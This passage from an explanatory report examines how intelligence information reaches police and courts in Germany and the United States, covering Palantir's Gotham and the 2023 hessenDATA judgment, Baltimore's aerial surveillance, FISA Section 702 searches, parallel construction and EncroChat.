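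The complaint also challenges transfers for official suitability checks, including those under the laws on weapons, aviation security, residence and citizenship. The service needs factual indications that the transfer is necessary to protect a particularly weighty interest, but the rule does not require an identifiable danger. KM8 acknowledges that the Court has hinted it might accept a lower threshold for preventing risks from particular people or groups, but objects that the wording extends to everyday residence and employment checks. The people concerned will usually not find out about the transfer, because the statute requires notice of some kinds of surveillance but not of transfers to other public bodies.

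A larger reform may weaken the reasoning behind the test. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) reports that the Bundestag has passed a law allowing the domestic intelligence service to analyse data with AI and run biometric image searches of the internet. The service will also be able to act against some threats itself, for example by blocking data flows in a cyberattack or disabling weapons. In August, DW expected the reform to take effect in early 2027.

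The Court had accepted lower surveillance thresholds for the services because they could not act on what they learned. In *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, a civil rights group's response to the July draft, Görlitz (2026) argues that a service with operational powers can't keep those lower thresholds. She also considers the draft's sharing rules below the Court's standards. In *Vom Aufklären zum Abwehren*, Timu (2026) finds that the draft keeps the police and the service apart as organisations but breaks down the division between their roles.

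Goschler (2026), in *Das Trennungsgebot zwischen Misstrauensspiralen und kämpferischer Demokratie*, is more critical of the old arrangement. He argues that separation itself encouraged the service to watch far too much, and that its new powers should come with a restriction to concrete threats. The detectives' association BDK (2026) supported stronger services but wanted clearer rules where their work overlaps with that of police and courts.

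### Informal routes

Agencies do much of their sharing through working arrangements, though formal rules still apply. In *fusion centres*, staff from several agencies work together on the same threats. The United States has a national network of them, run by states and cities with federal support. Germany's joint counter-terrorism centre in Berlin brings together about forty agencies, including military counter-intelligence. The police and intelligence services there keep separate analysis units, and each agency formally shares information under its own statute. But staff can also share information by talking in meetings, which may leave no record.

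A fusion centre can also give weak information an official appearance. In 2012 a US Senate subcommittee examined 610 draft intelligence reports from fusion centres and found that the Department of Homeland Security had cancelled 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaching privacy rules. People wrote these reports, so the finding is evidence about fusion centres rather than about AI.

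Seconded staff are even harder to supervise. A police officer on loan to an intelligence service learns which people the service is interested in and takes that knowledge back to the police, even if no file is transferred. An intelligence analyst lent to the police may keep access to the home agency's systems and can check a name for a colleague in seconds. The law may treat the analyst's answer as a disclosure, but no one can review it unless someone records it.

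A service may also send a tip marked "lead only". The police are largely free to act on it, including by starting an inquiry, but can't cite it in a warrant application or in court. This protects the service's sources, but it also removes a judge's chance to ask how reliable the tip was.

Germany's counter-terrorism database limits what officers can do with a match. As the Federal Constitutional Court described it, an officer whose search produces a match normally sees basic details and the name of the agency that holds more. The officer may use these only to confirm the person's identity and prepare a request for the rest, which the other agency decides under the ordinary sharing rules. There is an exception for urgent dangers.

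A loophole in the original design let officers search the hidden fields, which included religion, ethnic origin and places visited, and receive the names and addresses of everyone who matched. They could therefore compile a list of suspects without any request to the agency that held the data. The Court ruled this out, and also objected to the number of people included merely for possible ties to terrorism. It noted that entries lacked context and could rest on uncertain predictions, and that the people listed did not know about them and had no practical way to contest them.

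### The case for sharing

The 9/11 Commission made the best-known case against strictly separating intelligence from criminal investigations, a barrier American officials called "the wall". In late August 2001, an FBI analyst told a criminal investigator in New York that he could not join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda member who had entered the country, because the information came from intelligence channels. Two weeks later, al-Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

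The commission found that the officials had misunderstood the rules. Al-Mihdhar's possible connection to the bombing of the warship USS Cole, which the investigator was working on, would have allowed the investigator to take part. This strengthens the case for sharing in one way, because it suggests that complicated conditions can block even the transfers they permit. An official who fears punishment for sharing too much, and expects none for sharing too little, will tend to stay silent. The commission wanted agencies to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share".

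According to beck-aktuell, German authorities prevented several planned terrorist attacks in recent years only because foreign services, such as those of the United States, gave them the decisive tip. The government cited this dependence as a reason for the 2026 reform.

Conditions need not prevent this kind of sharing. A tip about a planned attack would pass the German test because it is the clearest example of an identifiable danger to life. The commission itself recommended that the president protect privacy when setting guidelines for sharing. Under such conditions, the service would not pass on the stolen phone or the bare score, and withholding them would rarely lead to deaths.

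Fragments are a harder problem, because several agencies may each hold information that falls below the threshold but reveals a plot when combined. A database that shows only which agency holds a file partly solves this. An investigator who searched it for al-Mihdhar would have learned which agency to ask, but that agency would still have had to understand its own rules well enough to agree.

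## What happened when police bought software built for intelligence work?

Information can be scattered within a single police force too, much like the fragments that worried the 9/11 Commission. One database holds convictions, another holds every case an officer has opened, and the contents of a seized phone may be stored separately from both. Palantir sells software called Gotham that joins these sources so that officers can search them together. It developed its early software for intelligence analysts, and Gotham's later spread to police forces is probably the best-known transfer of such a tool.

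### How Gotham works

Gotham first turns records from different databases into common objects, such as people, vehicles, phone numbers, addresses and events, and stores the links between them. A burglary report becomes an event linked to the victim, a witness, the address and perhaps a car seen nearby.

It then has to identify which records describe the same person, which is called *entity resolution*. One database might list a Thomas Maier with a date of birth and phone number, and another a T. Meier with the same number. If the software or an officer merges the records of two different men, one man's file will include the other's police history. Police miss the link they bought the software to find when two records of the same man are left unmerged.

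Once the records are joined, an officer can start from a single item, such as a phone number, and find the people who called it, their cars, and the places where police recorded those cars. Gotham can display the results as a network, a map or a timeline. A link proves little by itself, since someone who called a suspect several times may be a plumber arranging a repair.

Matching rules and database searches can do most of this without machine learning, but customers can add it later. AG KRITIS, a German group of critical infrastructure specialists, warns in heise online's *Lower Saxony* that such a platform makes it possible to add AI and eventually predict crime.

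### From CIA funding to New Orleans

Palantir was founded in 2003, and In-Q-Tel, an investment fund created by the CIA, was an early backer. Intelligence analysts tried early versions of its software, and Palantir's engineers revised it to suit them. The company later sold it to the armed forces, police and, as a later section describes, immigration authorities.

The New Orleans police began using Palantir's software in 2012 as part of a campaign against murder. The company provided it for free, and few people outside the police and the mayor's office knew about it until the technology site The Verge reported on it in 2018. The police combined local records of gang membership, shootings and arrests, and used social network analysis to identify people whose connections suggested they might shoot someone or become a victim. Both the software and the method came from outside the police. The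 city let the arrangement lapse soon after the report.

Because the software was a gift, the New Orleans council had no purchase to vote on, and defence lawyers had little reason to ask whether it had played a part in a case. Murders fell in the city during some of these years, but the campaign also included social programmes and ordinary prosecutions, so the fall can't be credited to the software.

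### hessenDATA

The German state of Hesse bought Gotham in 2017 and runs it as hessenDATA, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (2023). The police were already using it when the state parliament passed a law authorising its use in 2018, as part of an act reorganising the state's intelligence service.

Hesse's interior minister told the Court that the platform automatically drew on three police databases. One held law enforcement data, another managed all proceedings, and the third stored information for future investigations. The platform also used phone traffic data, extracts from seized phones and internal police messages. It was not connected to the internet and used no data from the federal or state domestic intelligence services. The police had therefore adopted software built for intelligence work but not the intelligence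 services' data or results, in keeping with Germany's separation of police from intelligence.

That boundary may be less firm in practice. A search of police records could still find a name that an intelligence service lawfully gave the police years earlier and an officer typed into a case file. In general terms, the Court treats analysing data that another authority collected as using it for a new purpose, and notes that police must label data to keep to the purpose rules. Without a label, an officer who searches the platform can't tell an intelligence assessment from a police observation.

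By the end of 2022, 2,099 people, mostly criminal investigators, had access to hessenDATA, and they used it in about 14,000 cases a year. Around 2,000 of these concerned an existing danger. In the other 12,000, police used it to prevent serious offences they expected.

The state government argued that separate databases, each with its own users and rules, cause officers to miss signs of danger. It cited the NSU, a neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007 while investigators failed to connect the crimes. The case is a fair example of poor information flow, but investigators also spent years wrongly suspecting the victims' families and associates, and better software might have sped up that mistaken line of inquiry.

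Supporters also credit the software with specific successes; ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026) mentions murder and child abuse cases. A document of the Baden-Württemberg state parliament (Landtag) cites experience in Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia, where automated analysis produced conclusions that officers working by hand would have missed or reached hours or days later.

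This is a serious argument, because a delay of hours can matter after an attack or a kidnapping. But the evidence comes mostly from the authorities that use or want the software. The figure of 14,000 cases measures how often officers opened the platform. It doesn't measure how many cases they would have failed to solve without it, or how many innocent people they looked into because of it.

### The judgment of February 2023

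Journalists, lawyers and activists were among those who challenged the laws in Hesse and Hamburg. Hamburg had copied much of Hesse's law but had never used it. The police already held the data lawfully, so the Federal Constitutional Court had to explain why analysing it would intrude on people's rights again.

The Court gave two reasons. The first is purpose limitation. If a witness gave her name after a burglary, police need a separate justification to use it in a terrorism inquiry. The second is that police can combine records to produce something close to a full profile of a person, or an entirely new suspicion, that no single record would reveal. The Court observed that purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the reading and linking, which limited how much data police could analyse. Automated analysis is meant to remove that limit, so the principle may no longer protect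 people enough on its own.

The seriousness of the intrusion depends mainly on which data and methods the law allows. *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its judgment, adds that the intrusion grows with the margin of error, the likelihood of discrimination and the difficulty of retracing the software's links. The conditions for using the analysis get stricter as the intrusion becomes more serious.

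| What the law allows the analysis to do | What can justify it |
|---|---|
| Build detailed profiles, or expose uninvolved people to a higher risk of investigation | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, limb or liberty |
| Intrude less, because the law restricts data and methods | An identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a lower threshold if the interest is particularly weighty |
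| Reveal no more than officers could realistically find by hand, or only locate dangerous places without producing personal information | Compliance with purpose limitation |

The two state laws fell into the strictest category because they restricted neither data nor methods. Their wording would have allowed self-learning systems, open-ended searches for statistical anomalies, and predictions of how dangerous a particular person was. Hamburg's legislators had tried to rule this out by writing "data interpretation" instead of "data analysis", but the Court found the change too unclear. It also rejected the argument that the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist, because it judges a law by what the law permits. The Court therefore did not find that hessenDATA had done any of these things.

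Both laws let police analyse data as a precaution, even when there was no identifiable danger. The Court declared Hamburg's provision void. It let Hesse keep using its provision until 30 September 2023 at the latest, because it was important to police work there, but set conditions. Officers needed specific facts suggesting that someone had already committed a particularly serious offence, and grounds to expect similar offences that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. They had to justify each analysis in writing and exclude data from phone taps, informants and other highly intrusive sources.

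The decision affected the provision behind about six in seven uses of the platform in Hesse. The Court did not rule on the power to analyse data in response to an existing danger, because the complaints against it were inadmissible. It also did not decide whether people had adequate notice and remedies, or whether the safeguards were sufficient for AI, because those complaints were inadmissible too. The Hesse police could keep using Gotham, and other states could buy it if they wrote better laws.

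### New state laws and new complaints

Many states did legislate. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of new federal and state proposals after the judgment. By 2026, Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia, Bavaria, Berlin and Baden-Württemberg allowed automated police data analysis, according to *Always more Palantir laws*, in the re:publica conference programme, though not all of them use Gotham.

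Peglow, who heads the detectives' association BDK, urged the states to pass these laws as quickly as possible after the judgment. He complained that officers were fighting criminal and terrorist networks the same way they had 20 years earlier.

In some states the software again arrived before the law. Baden-Württemberg's police signed a contract with Palantir on 20 March 2025, according to Landtag von Baden-Württemberg records. A bill that would allow police to use such a platform followed six months later, the Landesregierung Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025). In Bavaria, the police tested the software for months on real people's data. The state's data protection commissioner learned of this from the press, as Constanze Kurz of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association,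 recounts in heise online's *Police Data Analysis*. Bavaria's framework agreement also let other states join without holding their own tenders.

A government that has already paid for software has a reason to write a law that fits it. The Court's approach works better if legislators first choose the data and methods, and the police then buy a product that stays within them. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, argue that choosing which databases to include is a particularly effective way to limit the intrusion, and find it hard to understand why legislators have used it so little.

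Hesse's amended law is back before the Constitutional Court. *Keine Geschäfte mit Palantir und Peter Thiel*, published by the civil rights organisation Humanistische Union, reports that one of the successful complainants from 2023 has filed again because he thinks the new version still falls short. The Chaos Computer Club (CCC) argues in a 2026 statement that the law does not settle what the system does, and that the permitted data, methods and results emerge only from the technical implementation. The alleged defect is close to the one the Court found in 2023, although the Court also said that legislators may leave some details to the authorities if those authorities document and publish them.

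Bäuerle counts complaints against two of the new laws. heise online's *Baden-Württemberg decides on the use of Palantir* lists legal action over three states: Bavaria, North Rhine-Westphalia and, again, Hesse. The counts may differ because North Rhine-Westphalia was an early adopter. The civil liberties group GFF has also said it will challenge Baden-Württemberg's law.

Concern about dependence on the supplier has probably changed more politicians' minds than the constitutional objections have. *Palantir und digitale Souveränität* (Esposito and Egbert, 2026) describes a dilemma for police forces whose computer systems have grown complicated over many years. Palantir offers them a finished solution, but a force that adopts it may come to depend on one company and its technology. AG KRITIS adds that Palantir's employees build and maintain the connections to police data, so they can see how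 the processing works and may be able to access the data.

Several states are looking for alternatives to Palantir. Hesse's licence is due to end in 2027, ntv reports, and Baden-Württemberg describes Gotham as a stopgap until a European product is ready. A motion in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg cites a June 2026 radio report that North Rhine-Westphalia's interior minister favours a European alternative. Heise online's *Digital Sovereignty* reports that Germany's domestic intelligence service has chosen French software over Palantir. Switching suppliers would reduce dependence on Palantir, but a French or German platform that links the same records would raise the same constitutional questions.

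### The federal bills

The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office, or BKA, and the Federal Police, who guard borders and railways. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), a bill of 26 May, would let the BKA merge and analyse any data it can access for its work in two situations. The first is when specific facts suggest that someone has committed an offence that is on the list permitting phone tapping and is serious in the individual case. The second is when facts suggest that a person will commit such an offence within a foreseeable time and in a roughly foreseeable way, against the state, a person's life, limb or liberty, or property of significant value.

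The second situation closely follows the Court's description of an identifiable danger, although it is doubtful whether all valuable property is as important as life or liberty. The bill is looser than the temporary conditions for Hesse in other respects, because it has a longer list of offences and no general ban on analysing data from phone taps or informants, though the BKA must still follow its rules on reusing data. The Court said its temporary conditions did not bind future legislators, so these differences alone don't make the bill unconstitutional.

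The bill also limits how the BKA could use the platform. The BKA could not connect it directly to the internet or to registers outside the police data rules, but it could add the results of targeted searches in them. It would have to give staff special training, log their access and avoid basing a decision that seriously harms someone solely on the analysis. It could not send personal data to another body for analysis. Setting up the system would cost about €41 million, and annual running costs would rise from about €21 million in 2027 to €27 million in 2030.

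Under the bill, the BKA's president, a deputy or an employee qualified to be a judge could order an analysis without court approval. The bill does require a court order, except in emergencies, before the BKA has a body outside the EU compare faces with images from the internet.

A companion bill would give prosecutors and police similar powers in criminal investigations. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, objects that the bill sets low thresholds and does not require a judge's order. She also argues that technology would increasingly influence which patterns look suspicious and therefore which investigations follow. The BDK welcomes the plan, arguing that offenders now organise in digital networks across borders and that traditional step-by-step detective work struggles to keep up.

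GFF (2026) complained that the April drafts would permit Gotham and let police data go to private companies for AI training. The May bill still allows both. It is neutral between products by its own description, and it lets the BKA give companies personal data to develop or train software if anonymising it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The recipients must keep the data secret, and data from the most intrusive surveillance is excluded.

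Rohrbach (2026) finds in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the federal bills leave important questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. The bill requires the BKA to ensure that discriminatory algorithms neither develop nor come into use, but its analysis provision sets out no test for finding them.

The Bundestag first debated the package on 8 July 2026, as dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026) reported. At a committee hearing on 21 September, experts' views ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). On 20 October the parliament's news service still described the analysis powers as planned. The government has not chosen a product. Justice minister Stefanie Hubig said in a newspaper interview that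 she does not expect federal agencies to use Palantir, according to osna.fm's *German Justice Minister Declines Palantir Software for Federal Agencies*.

### Is merging the data already unlawful?

Most of the argument so far concerns officers' searches, but Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects to the data storage that comes before them. To make quick searches possible, police copy records about suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool. Botta considers this a serious intrusion even if nobody ever runs an analysis. He argues that this storage alone makes the laws unconstitutional, because they set no time limits for it and no conditions for what may enter the pool.

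The 2023 judgment partly supports him. The Court treated joining previously separate data as part of the intrusion, and worried about people who appear in police files only by chance. But it applied the strict conditions to analysing the data, and did not hold that a merged database is unlawful before anyone searches it. Hesse can also reply that its platform regularly synchronises with the original databases, so a record deleted there disappears from the platform too, though this addresses the complaint about time limits better than the complaint about whose data is included.

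Read literally, the federal bill allows the BKA to merge data only once there is a suspicion or a foreseeable offence. Under that reading, the BKA would have to assemble the data for each case and would lose some of the speed that justifies the platform. If it instead keeps a merged pool ready for future cases, it will need to explain what authorises the merging before any case exists.

### Are these platforms high-risk?

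In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) considers police analysis tools usually high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to heise online's *Phantom Palantir*, the federal government told parliament that it could not make a final assessment of specific software while the European Commission's guidelines were pending.

Whether a platform is high-risk probably depends on which functions the police switch on. A tool that profiles people to find suspects is high-risk in the Commission's draft, but one that only retrieves every record containing a given phone number may not be AI. Many platforms can do both, and a software update could move a force's platform from one category to the other without a new purchase. A force could reasonably treat the whole platform as high-risk from the start, since it would otherwise have to reassess each new feature. Hesse may never face the question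 with its current system, because the high-risk duties begin in December 2027 and its licence is due to end that year.

Singelnstein and Dankenbring (2026) argue in *Palantir als Türöffner für die Dystopie* that mass data analysis and risk forecasts move police control further and further ahead of any concrete danger, a change that a product classification would not capture. Singelnstein is not a neutral observer, because he represented the complainants against Hesse's law in 2023, but the figures from Hesse fit his description, since most uses of hessenDATA were precautionary.

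### Aerial surveillance in Baltimore

Baltimore's police adopted an aerial surveillance method developed for the Iraq War. In the mid-2000s, a team led by Ross McNutt, then a US Air Force officer, developed a camera system called Angel Fire. An aircraft photographed a whole city about once a second. After a roadside bomb exploded, analysts could trace the bombers' vehicle back through the images to where it had come from. McNutt later founded a company, Persistent Surveillance Systems, to offer the technique to police.

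The company first flew over Baltimore in 2016, with private donors paying and no public announcement. The public learned of the flights that August from a Bloomberg Businessweek article. As in New Orleans, outside money let the police adopt a surveillance tool without the public debate that a budget request might have caused.

A second, public pilot ran from May to October 2020, again with philanthropic money. Planes covered about 90 per cent of the city for up to twelve hours a day, weather permitting. Each person appeared as a single dot. When someone reported a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, the company's analysts, rather than a machine-learning model, tracked the dots to and from the scene. They then compared the tracks with records from street cameras and number plate readers.

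The results are hard to interpret. Baltimore recorded 335 homicides in 2020, compared with 348 in 2019, but the planes flew for only half the year and the pandemic disrupted both crime and policing. Comparing the cases the planes filmed with those they missed could also mislead, because the planes flew by day and daylight shootings may be easier to solve anyway. The city cancelled the contract in February 2021, after a new mayor who opposed the flights took office.

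Community activists had already sued, and the case continued after the flights ended because the police still held part of the imagery. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled that looking at the data was a search and that running the programme without warrants violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches.

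The court rejected the city's argument that a dot identifies nobody. It said that people can be identified from their movements, since most return to the same home at night and leave it in the morning. Even with gaps after dark, several weeks of images combined with other police data could reveal where a person lived, worked and worshipped. The court relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court had required a warrant for a week of a suspect's phone location records.

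The German ruling used similar reasoning. A police officer may watch a car on a public street, just as a detective may read an old case file, but the law treats these activities differently when a system removes the practical limits on how much police can watch or read. Neither ruling depended on the tool's military or intelligence origin. The dissenting judges in the Baltimore case thought the majority had exaggerated what blurred daytime images could reveal and had prevented a city with one of the country's highest murder rates from trying something new.

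## How does foreign surveillance end up in criminal cases?

The FBI can read some Americans' private emails without a warrant if an intelligence agency collected them while watching a foreigner abroad, whereas police in Baltimore needed a warrant to follow blurred dots across weeks of aerial images. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, provides the legal basis. Agents find the emails with plain searches for terms such as a name or an address.

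### From a foreign target to an FBI search

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, explains the approval process in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Each year the director and the Attorney General submit certifications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. The certifications list the kinds of intelligence the government wants and set rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what it collects. The court reviews the rules but does not approve individual targets.

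The certifications cover foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the international drug trade. The court rejected the first drug application because the rules of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, were not clear enough that information about Americans had to be necessary to foreign intelligence.

Analysts then pick targets. Each target must be a foreigner they reasonably believe is abroad and expect to have or exchange foreign intelligence. The government gives the target's email address or phone number to the company that provides the service, and the company hands over the communications. ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before.

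Suppose a target in Istanbul exchanges emails with a student in Ohio. No agency may target the student under Section 702, but the email provider hands over her messages along with his. Officials call this *incidental collection*. The messages go into storage before anyone decides whether they contain foreign intelligence. The FBI receives only the communications of targets relevant to a full national security investigation it already has open. In 2025, these made up about 3 per cent of targets, or roughly 10,600.

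An FBI agent who later becomes interested in the student can type her name or email address into the database. The search retrieves messages already collected, which the agent would have needed a court order to collect from her directly. The agent must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence. Unlike the German test for transfers, Section 702 does not require that the FBI could have collected the messages itself.

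Until April 2024 the FBI could also search purely for evidence of a crime. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) then banned such searches, except to counter a threat to someone's life or safety, or to meet a legal duty to preserve or disclose evidence. The FBI made 1,081 searches under the disclosure exception in the year to November 2025. Some of these may help defendants, because prosecutors have to hand over evidence that favours the defence.

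Messages collected through foreign surveillance can end up in a criminal case because terrorism is both a crime and a subject of foreign intelligence. The NSA may also pass evidence of a crime to law enforcement. The Attorney General must approve any use in court, and prosecutors must notify the defendant if they intend to use information obtained or derived from the surveillance. Prosecutors can use this information as evidence against an American mainly in cases involving national security or certain serious crimes.

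Foreign surveillance is rarely used in criminal cases, at least officially. ODNI counts twelve criminal cases between 2023 and 2025 in which prosecutors gave notice of FISA evidence, none of it from Section 702. In the same years, the FBI opened no investigation of an American for an ordinary crime on the basis of Section 702 material. These figures don't include searches that only guide an investigation already under way, and they depend on what officials consider "derived" from surveillance.

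### Counting the searches

The Justice Department inspector general's 2025 review, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices*, reproduces ODNI's figures for FBI searches about Americans through 2024. ODNI's latest report adds figures for 2025.

| Twelve months to November | Search terms | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% |
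| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The FBI used to count every search, which produced a figure of up to 3.4 million for 2021. It now counts each distinct term once, however often agents use it. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article arguing for a warrant requirement, links the drop to 57,094 to this change. But the 2022 figure of 119,383 already excludes duplicates, so the number of terms did fall by roughly half after 2022.

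The table counts search terms, not people. One person can account for several terms, such as a name, a passport number and two email addresses. Agents can also run many terms together as a batch, and if one of fifty belongs to an American, the system counts all fifty. Most of the jump in 2021 came from batches in a single investigation into foreign hackers who attacked US infrastructure.

### Did the 2024 rules cause the fall?

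RISAA requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search about an American in advance. The agent has to give written reasons, and the law made the Justice Department audit each search afterwards. The government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) presents a 94 per cent drop in these searches between 2022 and 2025 alongside a list of improvements since the law passed.

The timing does not support crediting RISAA with most of the drop. The largest fall came in late 2021, after the FBI changed its systems so that searches left out Section 702 data unless the agent chose to include it. A few months earlier, it had begun requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. More than half of the drop since 2022 had happened by November 2023, five months before the law passed.

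The law is a more plausible cause of the fall in 2024, but it was in force for only about seven of the twelve months counted. In September 2023, the FBI had already started requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of any size, and it ran no batches from December 2023 through February 2024.

The inspector general acknowledges that nobody has analysed the causes properly. FBI and Justice Department staff blamed paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment, which some agents called "FISA jail". Several worried that colleagues were avoiding searches they should make. The interviewed agents who run searches denied being reluctant to do so, but had heard of others who were.

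Compliance also began to improve before RISAA became law. In internal FBI audits, which included searches of other FISA data, 82 per cent of sampled searches from 2020–21 met the legal standard, compared with 96 per cent from 2021–22. In RISAA's first year, Justice Department lawyers found that 98.6 per cent of 9,089 recorded searches about Americans followed all the rules. Many of the errors were typing mistakes or missing approvals.

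However, the FBI did not record some searches. In August 2024 those lawyers learned of a filter that let agents pick someone from a list of people in contact with a target and read that person's messages. The FBI had not treated use of the filter as a search, so it kept no log and asked for no approval. It switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with the usual controls.

Just Security is right that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown, but the decline may still have been real. The filter only narrowed the results of a search that an agent had already made, and earlier counts may have missed such uses too. The Justice Department's lawyers thought most of these uses would probably have met the legal standard, but they had no records to check.

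A newer ruling may concern similar tools. Wyden (2026), Senator Ron Wyden's letter to fellow senators, refers to a secret court opinion of 17 March describing serious abuses that affect Americans' rights. The American Prospect (2026), citing government talking points obtained by the New York Times, reports that the court told agencies to rebuild filter tools to follow the search rules. The government has not published the opinion, so the official compliance rate may not reflect everything the court found.

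### A law that has expired but still operates

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives failed to extend it, but surveillance did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations, and the orders issued to companies under them, remain valid until they expire. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that supports a warrant requirement, says the court approved the current certifications on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027.

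After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. ODNI estimates that orders based on probable cause covered only 606 targets in 2025, so most of the programme would probably end.

Supporters want to attach renewal to the annual defence authorisation bill before the new Congress meets. On 12 November, Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from a coalition opposed to this plan. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news summary of 4 December, negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November. One bill before Congress would extend the law unchanged, and another would require a warrant for searches about Americans. The old law also allowed searches to vet foreign travellers,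 which the next section covers.

Just Security points out that the government's former argument, that a warrant rule would overwhelm the courts, is less persuasive at 7,413 searches a year than at 200,000. A better objection is that agents often search before they have probable cause, sometimes to find out whether an American is in danger. In 2025, 786 search terms were mainly meant to protect the person searched for, such as a possible victim of foreign hackers, while about 3,900 concerned someone the FBI was investigating. A warrant rule could exempt the protective searches and still cover most of those likely to lead to prosecution.

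### *United States v. Hasbajrami*

Federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent US resident living in Brooklyn, at a New York airport in September 2011. He was on his way to join an armed group in Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorism and received 15 years in prison. Prosecutors had told him that they had evidence from ordinary FISA surveillance, but not that some of it derived from Section 702.

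Hasbajrami learned this in 2014. The Justice Department had told the Supreme Court that defendants would receive such notice. It then discovered that prosecutors were not giving it and began reviewing old cases. Hasbajrami withdrew his plea and challenged the evidence. When a judge ruled against him, he pleaded guilty again but kept the right to appeal.

In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that the government could collect a defendant's messages without a warrant because it was lawfully targeting foreigners abroad. But it also held that searching the stored messages for information about him had to be reasonable in its own right under the Fourth Amendment. The court did not know enough about the searches to decide whether they were reasonable, so it sent the case back to the lower court.

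The trial court ruled in December 2024 that the searches had been unconstitutional. Although the messages had been collected lawfully, the FBI still needed a warrant or a recognised exception to the warrant requirement to search them for information about an American, and it had neither.

The judge accepted Hasbajrami's constitutional argument but did not exclude the evidence, and his conviction stood. American courts exclude unlawfully obtained evidence mainly to deter misconduct by investigators. Excluding it deters little when agents reasonably relied on the law as it stood at the time, and the judge found that these agents had acted in good faith.

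The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerns searches from long before the 2024 rules. Still, agents in later cases will find it harder to claim good faith once courts have condemned the practice. Hasbajrami could bring his challenge only because prosecutors eventually told him about the surveillance.

### Parallel construction

Investigators can avoid that kind of challenge by never mentioning the surveillance. In August 2013 the Reuters journalists John Shiffman and Kristina Cooke reported on the Special Operations Division, a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The unit worked with about two dozen agencies, including the FBI, the CIA and the NSA, and passed on tips from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps, informants and a large database of phone records. Agents had instructions in internal documents to omit the unit from reports, court statements and testimony.

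The method, which agents call *parallel construction*, might begin with a message to watch for a certain lorry at a certain truck stop. Local police follow the lorry until the driver commits a traffic offence, then pull him over and bring a drug-sniffing dog. The case file begins with the traffic stop. Every statement in it may be true, but it gives the false impression that the police found the drugs by luck.

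DEA officials told Reuters that the practice was legal, decades old and necessary to protect sources. They have a point about the stop itself. The Supreme Court held in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that a real traffic offence justifies a stop even if the officer had another motive. Courts also accept evidence that the police could have obtained independently of an unlawful search.

A court can't check whether the evidence was independent, though, if it doesn't know there was an earlier search. The officer's search of the lorry seems to be the start of the case, so the driver's lawyer can contest only that search and has no reason to ask whether the interception was lawful, how reliable the tip was, or whether the intercept contains something that helps the defence.

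Prosecutors can be misled too. One told Reuters that a DEA agent had attributed a tip in a Florida case to an informant. When the prosecutor pressed for details, a supervisor admitted that the tip came from an NSA intercept. The prosecutor lost confidence in the investigation and never filed charges. In a 2019 review of the DEA's bulk data programmes, the Justice Department's inspector general criticised training material that said the results of one programme could not be shared with prosecutors.

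Reuters found an established practice, but no one outside government can show how many convictions depended on it or how often such tips are wrong. A search that finds drugs may lead to a trial, but one that finds nothing usually ends at the roadside. If the tips came from an AI system, its mistakes would therefore be less likely to reach a court than its correct tips.

### EncroChat

In the largest European case, investigators disclosed where their evidence came from but kept the method secret. EncroChat sold modified phones that sent encrypted messages, and many of its customers were drug traffickers. French investigators traced its servers to Roubaix. From 1 April 2020, they sent the phones software disguised as an update, which copied messages before they were encrypted.

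According to the EU's Court of Justice, the software reached 32,477 users in 122 countries, about 4,600 of them in Germany. France shared the data through Europol, which had counted 6,558 arrests worldwide by June 2023. This was a simple output transfer, because the software only copied data, without assessing anyone.

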